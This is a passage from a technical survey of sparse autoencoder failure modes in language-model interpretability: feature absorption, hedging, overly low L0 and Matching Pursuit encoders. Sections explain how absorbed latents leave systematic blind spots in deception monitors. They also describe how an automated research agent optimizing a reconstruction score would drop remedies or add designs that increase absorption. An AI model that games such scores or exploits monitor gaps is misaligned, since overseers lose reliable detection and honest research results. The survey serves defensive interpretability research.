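$$e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. At $\delta = 1$, the specific latent adds the whole letter direction, and the general latent's encoder output cancels to zero whenever "short" is present.

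On the input $f_1$, the general latent fires at 1 and the specific latent at 0, so the reconstruction is $f_1$. On the input $f_1 + f_2$, the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent at 1, which gives

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The terms with $\delta$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty is the sum of the activations, which is 1 on the first kind of input and $2 - \delta$ on the second. Its average is

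$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The average penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs. If a quarter of the inputs start with S and a fifth of those are "short", then $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The average penalty is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

L0, unlike the L1 penalty, drops only at full absorption. For any $\delta$ below 1, both latents still fire on "short", so the pair adds 0.30 to L0. At $\delta = 1$, the general latent stops firing on "short" and the pair adds only 0.25. Partial absorption therefore doesn't improve the frontier score in this example, but the L1 penalty decreases smoothly with $\delta$, so gradient descent can follow it to full absorption, which does improve the score.

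The proof has a loophole. The specific latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, and the loss doesn't charge for this. Many SAEs close the loophole by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, or by including its length in the penalty as Templeton and colleagues did. The specific latent must then fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to make the same contribution, and the average penalty becomes

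$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

The square root always grows more slowly than $\delta$, so the penalty still falls as $\delta$ increases, from 0.30 to about 0.27. The reduction is smaller, though, at 0.03 instead of 0.05. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for features of any strength. The reduction in L0 doesn't depend on the length of the decoder directions.

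Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which an SAE keeps a direction for fruit and loses the separate ones for apple, banana and pear. In their model, each child direction is the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. When $k$ children are present, the SAE can fire $k$ child latents with no error, or one parent latent with a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, the parent alone is cheaper when

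$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

By Chanin and colleagues' definition, the child latents have already absorbed the parent, since each contains the parent's direction. A dictionary that kept the parent and the perpendicular parts separate would need $k + 1$ latents for the same perfect reconstruction, so it is never the optimal choice. The threshold marks where an SAE drops specific concepts, but it doesn't predict when a general latent develops gaps.

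### What trained SAEs do with known features

The proof compares SAEs within one family of weights, so it does not show whether training would find the absorbed solution. Chanin and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When all four occurred independently, an L1 SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, still on 5 percent of inputs. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of features 0 and 1. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly.

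Real features vary in strength, so the researchers also let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly. The SAE then gave these activations:

| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is partial absorption. The numbers fit the unit-length formula with $\delta = 0.78$, since $1 - 0.78 = 0.22$ and $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$. The specific latent always adds 0.78 of the general direction, and the general latent adds whatever is missing. If $\delta$ were 1, the specific latent would add too much whenever the general feature was slightly weak, and the general latent could not subtract the excess. When both features are present, the general latent now fails to fire only if the general feature's strength is below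 about 0.78.

An imperfect hierarchy weakens absorption further. In another test, feature 1 occurred with feature 0 95 percent of the time and alone the other 5 percent. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. When feature 1 occurred alone, its latent added about 0.3 of the general direction, which caused a squared error of about 0.1. Absorption therefore adds reconstruction error when the specific feature can occur without the general one. Many facts about tokens have no such exceptions. For example, "short" always starts with S.

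TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they have a fixed number of slots, and absorption frees some. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ on twelve perpendicular features. Ten occurred independently on 15 percent of inputs. The parent occurred on 40 percent, and the child on 60 percent of the parent's inputs. The average number of features present was thus

$$10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$$

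With two slots per input, a dictionary that gives every feature its own latent must leave out at least 0.14 features per input on average, and each omission adds a squared error of 1. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the SAE needs only 1.90 slots per input on average, so it can represent every feature. The trained SAE showed clear absorption.

Gradient descent can also reach this solution gradually. The general latent fires at only $1 - \delta$ on the child's inputs, so it is among the first that the SAE drops when there are too few slots. Dropping it causes a squared error of $(1-\delta)^2$, which training can reduce by raising $\delta$. The freed slot helps only if another feature can use it, which is probably almost always true, since SAEs on language models typically leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained.

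### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by studying the first letter of a token, because this concept has reliable labels and clear special cases. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way, and recorded the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they used a logistic regression probe as the standard of comparison and took the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

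None of the Gemma Scope SAEs tested matched the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. No single L0 was best for all letters, so tuning sparsity can't solve the problem for every concept at once.

The SAE with latents 6510 and 1085 has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on its own tokens, so the two latents add similar amounts of the probe's direction.

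The researchers also checked that the language model uses this contribution. They took the logit of the right letter (the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token) and subtracted the average logit of the 25 wrong letters. Then they set one latent at a time to zero, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that nothing else changed. Removing latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the probe direction from latent 1085's contribution, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model gets the information that "short" starts with S from a latent that a person would label "the word 'short'".

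To measure how common this is, they defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There may be several, since the concept can also split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on these tokens.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next.

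The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the exact values seem to matter little. They expect any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 to work as well as 1.0.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. A wider dictionary has room for more latents for individual words, and a lower L0 means fewer latents are active on each token, so leaving one off helps more.

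The metric probably understates the problem. It misses cases where several latents absorb a concept together and cases where the main latent fires weakly rather than not at all. It also can't detect absorption in Gemma-2-2B after layer 17, because around layer 18 the model copies the letter information to the position where it will write its answer. After that, removing a latent at the original word has no effect.

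Karvonen and colleagues revised the metric for SAEBench to cover these cases. Instead of removing latents, they measure how much of the probe direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. The absorption score for a token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

where $M$ is the contribution of the main latents and $A$ that of the others. If the main latent supplies a quarter of the letter direction and other latents supply the rest, the score is 0.75. The score works at every layer and registers partial absorption. However, with the default settings, $A$ includes every latent whose decoder direction points even slightly along the probe. In a crowded dictionary, some of that is ordinary interference, so a small score may not indicate absorption at all. Absorption figures are safest to compare within a single paper, where the metric and the language model are the same.

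With this version, absorption again increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and it was lower in SAEs with a higher L0. All these results, which are about spelling, show that the mechanism operates in real models. They don't measure how large the gaps are in latents for concepts such as deception, for which nobody has comparable labels.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. The SAE must reconstruct the input from all its latents, and also from only the latents before each cut-off. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs, the main part of the loss is

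$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

The first few latents are most useful if they represent general concepts. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" comes before a cut-off and the latent for "short" comes after it. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the full reconstruction is still fine, but the reconstruction from only the latents before the cut-off lacks the "starts with S" direction.

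In the two-feature example, this adds $p_{11}\delta^2$ to the loss, while absorption saves $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ in L1 penalty. The best value of $\delta$ is then $\lambda/2$, which is small when the sparsity coefficient is small. Without the added term, it would be 1. The protection applies only when a cut-off separates the two latents. If both come before the first cut-off, every reconstruction includes both, and the incentive to absorb is unchanged.

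In an SAE with 300 latents on a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for both names, but its general latent for female words still fired on them.

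The Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

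Bussmann and colleagues expected somewhat worse reconstruction, since the nested loss prevents the SAE from saving latents through splitting and absorption. This seems to affect the language model's performance less than the reconstruction score. At higher L0, the model predicted text about as well with the Matryoshka reconstructions as with those from the other SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs are also prone to feature hedging, in which a group with too few latents blends correlated features.

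### Newer remedies and what they cost

Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty called C2R to an ordinary SAE. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, then multiplies the pair's squared cosine similarity by the sum of their activities. A latent's activity is the square root of its summed squared activations across a batch. In the two-feature example with decoder directions of length 1, the squared similarity rises from 0 without absorption to 0.5 with full absorption. The combined activity, divided by the square root of the batch size, rises only from 0.72 to 0.76. So almost all the pressure against absorption in this example comes from the similarity factor. This may be why OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of activity, does nearly as well.

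Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. They measured reconstruction with a KL score, which compares the language model's predictions before and after inserting the SAE. A score of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means the SAE is no better than replacing the activations with zeros.

| SAE design | KL score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
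| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.082 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.9628 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.036 |

C2R removed about two thirds of the absorption with no measurable loss in the KL score. This is good evidence that an SAE can avoid most absorption without giving up much reconstruction. But the KL score, like loss recovered, uses zeroed activations as its baseline, so any decent reconstruction scores close to 1. Jin and colleagues don't list explained variance among their metrics, and C2R may reduce it more.

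The result also varies between models. On Llama 3 8B, C2R cut absorption from 0.147 to 0.041 and left the KL score almost the same. On Qwen3-8B, absorption was only 0.007 without C2R, and C2R lowered the KL score from 0.9889 to 0.9874. These were single runs, so small differences may be noise. More training data is not a substitute for the penalty, since absorption rose slightly, to 0.21, when Jin and colleagues doubled the data for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B to a billion tokens.

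*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text. This may work in a similar way to the toy model, where absorption weakened once the specific feature sometimes occurred alone. The method consistently reduced absorption on Pythia 160M and Gemma-2-2B, and it improved results on a set of other tests. It should still make the SAE less sparse, because "short" always starts with S in ordinary text, and an SAE that has stopped absorbing must fire an additional latent there.

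*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses Matching Pursuit SAEs. These pick latents one at a time, like the design that had the highest explained variance but a poor F1 on SynthSAEBench. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), Matching Pursuit recovered the structure of a synthetic dataset with correlated features at several levels, which BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct. It is less clear whether Matching Pursuit removes the incentive to absorb. On the input $f_1 + f_2$, a latent that points along the sum has a larger dot product with the input than a latent for either feature alone, so the SAE would select it first and have nothing left to reconstruct.

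*Tree SAE* also objects that all these hierarchical designs learn their latents independently and don't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. That record would help someone find gaps in a general latent by showing where to check.

### How the score treats absorption

If two SAEs have the same width and L0 but only one absorbs features, that one needs fewer active latents for each hierarchy and can use the others for more features, so it explains more variance. Absorption therefore raises the frontier score, and the gain can be considerable. Every English word has a first letter, so absorbing the first-letter feature on all words would lower L0 by up to 1, which is a fortieth of the active latents at an L0 of 40. Words also have a part of speech, a language and a topic, and a latent for a single word can absorb general features of all these kinds.

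Optimizing the score can thus lead an agent to discard remedies for absorption. At an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE explains two percentage points less variance, so its squared error is 7 percent higher. It trains more slowly, so the gap would be wider in a search with short training runs, like Chanin's. An agent could also invent designs that increase absorption. For example, it might let the strongest latent suppress others with similar directions, which would look like a sensible way to avoid redundancy.

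C2R is a milder case, because the score hardly reacts to it. Jin and colleagues tried several strengths of the penalty:

| Strength of C2R penalty | KL score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9598 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.9629 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.9638 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 0.9633 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.9629 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.9521 | 0.043 |

They chose a strength of 5, the largest that didn't harm reconstruction. An agent that looked only at the KL score would choose 0.5 and keep 87 percent of the absorption. The differences in score between strengths of 0.1 and 5 are small enough to be noise, so a different strength could score best in another set of runs. Within that range, chance would largely determine how much absorption the agent kept.

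The best counterevidence is that a higher score doesn't always come with more absorption when the designs differ in other ways. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, L1 SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the most absorption, so an agent that switched from L1 to BatchTopK would improve both. But this seems to be a one-time gain from replacing a poor design. Among the better designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but scored below TopK and BatchTopK on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier.

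### Monitors that can't afford to miss cases

Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent as a monitor, for instance to detect deception in a language model, because a monitor needs high recall. People usually check a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, which tests precision but can't reveal the cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues warn that a latent with such gaps can create a false sense of understanding.

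The gaps are also worse than random misses because they are concentrated in particular contexts. Suppose a deceptive passage gives the latent five chances to fire. If it missed each one independently with a probability of 0.1, it would miss all five in only one passage in 100,000. But if a latent for deception about money has absorbed the general direction, the monitor can miss all five chances in every passage about financial fraud, even if its average recall is still 0.9. A test set with few examples of fraud would not reveal this.

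A monitor could partly fix this by adding up what all active latents contribute along the general latent's decoder direction and flagging the input when the sum is high. In the proof, the total contribution along $f_1$ is the same for every $\delta$, because the specific latent supplies what the general one does not. The sum would therefore recover the absorbed cases, but it would also include interference from unrelated latents, which would cause false alarms. This amounts to using the decoder direction as a linear probe. Where labels exist, an ordinary probe on the activations is probably better, since the first-letter probes outperformed every SAE latent that Chanin and colleagues compared them with.

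## Better reconstruction from blended latents

Absorption needs two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Suppose an SAE has only one latent for these tokens because it needs the rest of its dictionary for other things. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that training makes this latent point mostly along the letter's direction and partly along the word's, although a latent that tracks only the letter would seem more sensible. They use the term feature hedging for this blending of correlated features, which happens when an SAE is too narrow to give every feature its own latent.

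### Why squared error favours a blend

Keep the numbers from the absorption example. The letter feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 20 percent of inputs, and together with the word feature $f_2$ on 5 percent. Let the single latent be a unit vector at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, with the same weights in the encoder and decoder:

$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

The reconstruction of $x$ is $(l \cdot x)\,l$, and its squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$. This equals $\sin^2\theta$ when only the letter feature is present and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are, so the average error is

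$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$, the latent matches the letter feature and the error is 0.05, all from the missing word feature. Tilting the latent slightly adds an error proportional to $\theta^2$ on letter-only inputs but removes an error proportional to $\theta$ on inputs that also contain the word feature, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or $\theta$ is about 13 degrees. The latent then contains 0.24 times as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these probabilities and found a ratio of about a quarter.

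The blended latent fires on the same 25 percent of inputs as the correct one, so L0 is the same. The frontier score is higher because the blended latent gives better reconstruction. Increasing the L1 penalty did not remove the blend.

Hedging does not require a hierarchy. If the latent fires at strength 1 whenever $f_1$ is present, squared error is lowest when the decoder bias supplies the average strength of $f_2$ without $f_1$, and the latent adds the difference:

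$$\text{amount of } f_2 \text{ in the latent} = \mathbb{E}[f_2 \mid f_1 \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[f_2 \mid f_1 \text{ absent}]$$

The difference is zero for independent features, and there the trained latent matched $f_1$ exactly. When $f_2$ was more common with $f_1$ than without it, the latent included some of $f_2$, although a strong L1 penalty could prevent this. When $f_2$ was less common with $f_1$, the latent included a negative amount of $f_2$, and no L1 penalty helped. SAEs with two latents recovered both features correctly in both correlated cases.

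### How hedging differs from absorption

Hedging and absorption can both affect a latent for a general concept, but they have different causes and respond to width in opposite ways.

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity requirement | squared reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for each feature | too few for all the features |
| Relation between the features | hierarchy | any correlation |
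| Effect on the general latent | goes silent on special cases but keeps its decoder direction | tilts in both encoder and decoder |
| Effect of adding latents | worse | milder |

Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. Language-model SAEs probably always hedge to some degree, since even the widest ones seem to miss features and most features correlate with others.

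To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. Absorption should not cause this shift, because it does not change the general latent's decoder direction. They compared the enlarged SAE with a copy of the original that had the same extra training but no new latents, and subtracted the shift along random directions.

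The SAEs tested on Gemma-2-2B had between 128 and 65,536 latents. Hedging was far higher in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero in every SAE. The measure may understate hedging in wide SAEs, because the 64 latents it adds can capture only a small part of what such an SAE still misses. A separate test added a single latent, which fired on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

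Matryoshka SAEs avoid much absorption but hedge more, because their smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the input alone, like a very narrow SAE. When features form a hierarchy, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group's loss gave an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs in which each group's loss had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's loss beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including sparse probing. An agent that tuned these weights by frontier score would probably set the inner weights to zero, since the inner losses can only pull the SAE away from the best full reconstruction.

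### An argument against the frontier

Too low an L0 has a similar effect to too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use this to argue that comparing SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity is unsound. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a correct SAE exists, with one latent for each true feature. The true L0 is the average number of features present per input.
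2. If a researcher sets the SAE's L0 below the true L0, the correct SAE must leave out some features that are present. Each omission costs the square of the feature's strength.
3. Tilting an active latent slightly towards an omitted feature recovers part of this cost, and the gain is larger than the error it causes elsewhere.
4. Some incorrect SAE with the same width and L0 therefore reconstructs better than the correct one.
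5. The frontier ranks SAEs of equal L0 by reconstruction, so it ranks the incorrect SAE higher.

They prove step 3 for a TopK SAE with perpendicular features, no biases, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ fires, feature $j$ is present, and latent $j$ misses the cut. Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If latent $i$ tilts towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then

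$$\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,\Pr(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

On all other inputs the error changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The correct SAE is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with five features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. When four of the features were positively correlated with the fifth, their latents all tilted towards it. When the correlations were negative, the latents tilted away from it, and when there was no correlation, they did not tilt. The formula does not explain the last two results, because strengths are always positive and it therefore predicts a positive blend whenever features occur together. The results probably differ because the trained SAEs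 have biases, which can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, as in the one-latent case.

In a model with 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11, the correct SAE had a squared error of 4.88 when limited to an L0 of 5. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, although every one of its latents was wrong. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features.

A low L0 can also favour absorption. In the paper's smallest example, one feature occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs and with a second feature on another 40 percent, and only one of two latents may fire on each input. The correct SAE has an average error of 0.4, and the paper's blended one has 0.154. An SAE with full absorption could bring the error to zero by pointing one latent along the first feature and the other along the sum of both.

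### Whether real SAEs have too low an L0

The argument does not apply at the true L0, where the correct SAE can reconstruct everything. Its practical importance therefore depends on the true L0, which nobody knows for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. When a common feature leaks into many latents, their decoder directions become more alike, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions should rise. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

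They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. If these SAEs are typical, a sparsity-reconstruction frontier that covers L0 values from 20 to 100 lies entirely in the range where blended latents can give better reconstruction.

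The L0 of 200 is a rough estimate. On one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost flat across a wide range of higher L0s, so the similarity measure is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the right one. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with only 25 latents did best near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. Still, the probing results don't depend on the similarity measure, and they also suggest that many SAEs are too sparse.

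Setting L0 too high also does damage, because many different dictionaries can then reconstruct the data well. But this seems easier to repair. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 during training still learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and moved up did not fully recover. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same problem, reports another remedy, tested in a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. Training at an L0 of 4 blended the latents, and training at 8 broke most of them. Training on the losses at both L0s together, with 20 times the weight on the loss at 8, recovered every feature.

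Blended latents also make a language model harder to steer. Researchers sometimes try to change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. If the latent is a blend, this adds several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occur naturally. A blend can also contain negative amounts of other features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

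### SynthSAEBench

These toy models have at most 50 features. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built with 16,384, is closer in scale to a language model. Its data have three properties that make the task hard:

- Hierarchy. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. A parent's children exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal.
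- Correlation. Beyond the trees, some features occur together more or less often than chance.
- Superposition. The directions overlap, and a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have this much overlap if it stored a billion features.

The most common features occur on up to 40 percent of inputs and the rarest on 0.05 percent, and each input contains 34 features on average. The SAEs deliberately have too few latents, 4,096, because SAEs on language models probably always have fewer latents than there are features.

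Besides F1, the benchmark measures how well the latents' decoder directions match those of the features. A matching algorithm pairs latents with features one-to-one, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, $d_i$ is the direction of its matched feature, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Despite its name, MCC as defined here compares the directions of latents and features rather than their firings.

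Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC despite their poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures. Raising L0 increased the latents' recall but lowered their precision, as in real language models.

Strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1. Hedging would produce this result, because a latent that blends correlated features can reconstruct more of the input.

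Hedging also seems to limit MCC. In *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin reports that the best published SAE had an MCC of 0.78. Chanin also trained a decoder alone, with 4,096 latents, and gave it the true feature activations to rule out encoder errors. MCC still reached only about 0.87. This suggests that even an SAE whose latents fire at exactly the right times can have blended decoder directions. The blending might go unnoticed when the latents are used as detectors, but it could make steering with them have the wrong effect.

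### Matching Pursuit SAEs

A standard encoder computes all latent activations at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE instead starts with the whole input as the residual, the part still to be explained, and repeats two steps:

1. Choose the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
2. Add that latent's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the residual.

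After $k$ rounds, up to $k$ latents are active. Each choice depends on the previous ones, so the encoder can find combinations that a standard encoder misses, but the SAE can also fit things that are not features.

Suppose an input contains two features of strength 1 whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.15, and the dictionary is correct. The SAE first selects one feature's latent at strength 1.15, because the other feature's overlap adds to the dot product. Subtracting this removes too much, so after the second feature's latent has fired, a residual of length about 0.15 remains, pointing mostly opposite to the first feature's direction. Neither correct latent has a positive dot product with this residual, so if the SAE has a third round, it selects a latent for an absent feature whose direction does. This false firing improves the reconstruction.

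Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but had lower F1 and MCC, while every other design explained less variance. The researchers conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

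*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compares SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values of 85 and 265. At both levels, Matching Pursuit explained the most variance and Matryoshka the least. Matching Pursuit did worst on a suite of more than 140 probing datasets, with either 1 or 16 latents per probe. It also showed much more absorption than BatchTopK, although its designers had intended it to handle hierarchies better. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and does not consider the analysis rigorous, but the results agree with those from synthetic data.

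### The case for stronger encoders

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder cannot always find the best sparse code, even when the data contain enough information to do so. An SAE with $n$ latents and $d$ input dimensions computes all $n$ activations from a single linear map, so before the nonlinearity they can vary in at most $d$ independent ways, too few to recover every sparse combination of more than $d$ features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) repeats the point that a restricted encoder can miss better codes.

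O'Neill and colleagues also report that more expressive encoders found more interpretable features in GPT-2, so a more expressive encoder does not have to make latents worse. But their theorem is about finding the right code, and a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee that the code is right.

Synthetic data built from linear features may also be unfair to Matching Pursuit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that an encoder can access some features in real networks only after subtracting others, and reports meaningful features of this kind in vision-language models. SynthSAEBench contains no such features, nor any that vary along a curve, and its paper acknowledges that real networks may have other properties that nobody has thought to include.

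Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SynthSAEBench is a lower-bound test. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are linear directions, so a design that fails when this is exactly true is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is strong against the claim that standard SAEs perform poorly because features are nonlinear. It is weaker when applied to a design intended for other kinds of features, which could do badly on linear data and still be useful on real networks. The Gemma-2-2B results therefore matter because they show Matching Pursuit doing worse on a real model too, at least for the concepts in the probing datasets.

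### What the score does with blended latents

At a fixed width and an L0 below the true value, the frontier score rises as latents become more blended. Gradient descent already produces these blends, and an agent that prevented them would get a lower score. If the agent can also choose the width, it can improve the score by adding latents, which reduces hedging but makes absorption and splitting worse. Comparing SAEs at a higher L0 would reduce the incentive to blend, provided that whoever sets the target L0 has a reasonable estimate of the true value and the agent cannot change the target.

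With width and L0 fixed, the encoder can still vary. In the Gemma-2-2B comparison, an agent choosing among the designs would have picked Matching Pursuit because it had the highest explained variance, even though it had the worst probing results. Slow training offers some protection against this choice, since Matching Pursuit SAEs took about a day to train and comparable standard ones took about two hours. But a version that always runs a fixed number of rounds trained more than three times faster than the others and reconstructed slightly better.

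An agent can also make a standard encoder more expressive in small steps. One of the designs that Claude found on SynthSAEBench repeatedly refines its latent activations before reconstructing the input. A little refinement improved F1. In Chanin's follow-up tests, more than three rounds raised explained variance further, but the latents no longer tracked the true features well. Claude had a reason to stop because it was optimizing for performance against the known features, but an agent scored on explained variance would have had a reason to add more rounds.

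## Dead latents: capacity that is never used

Hedging gets worse when an SAE has too few latents, and dead latents reduce the number it can use. A dead latent is one that never fires over a large sample of inputs. It adds nothing to any reconstruction, so an SAE with 16,384 latents, half of them dead, can do no more than one with 8,192.

### What counts as dead

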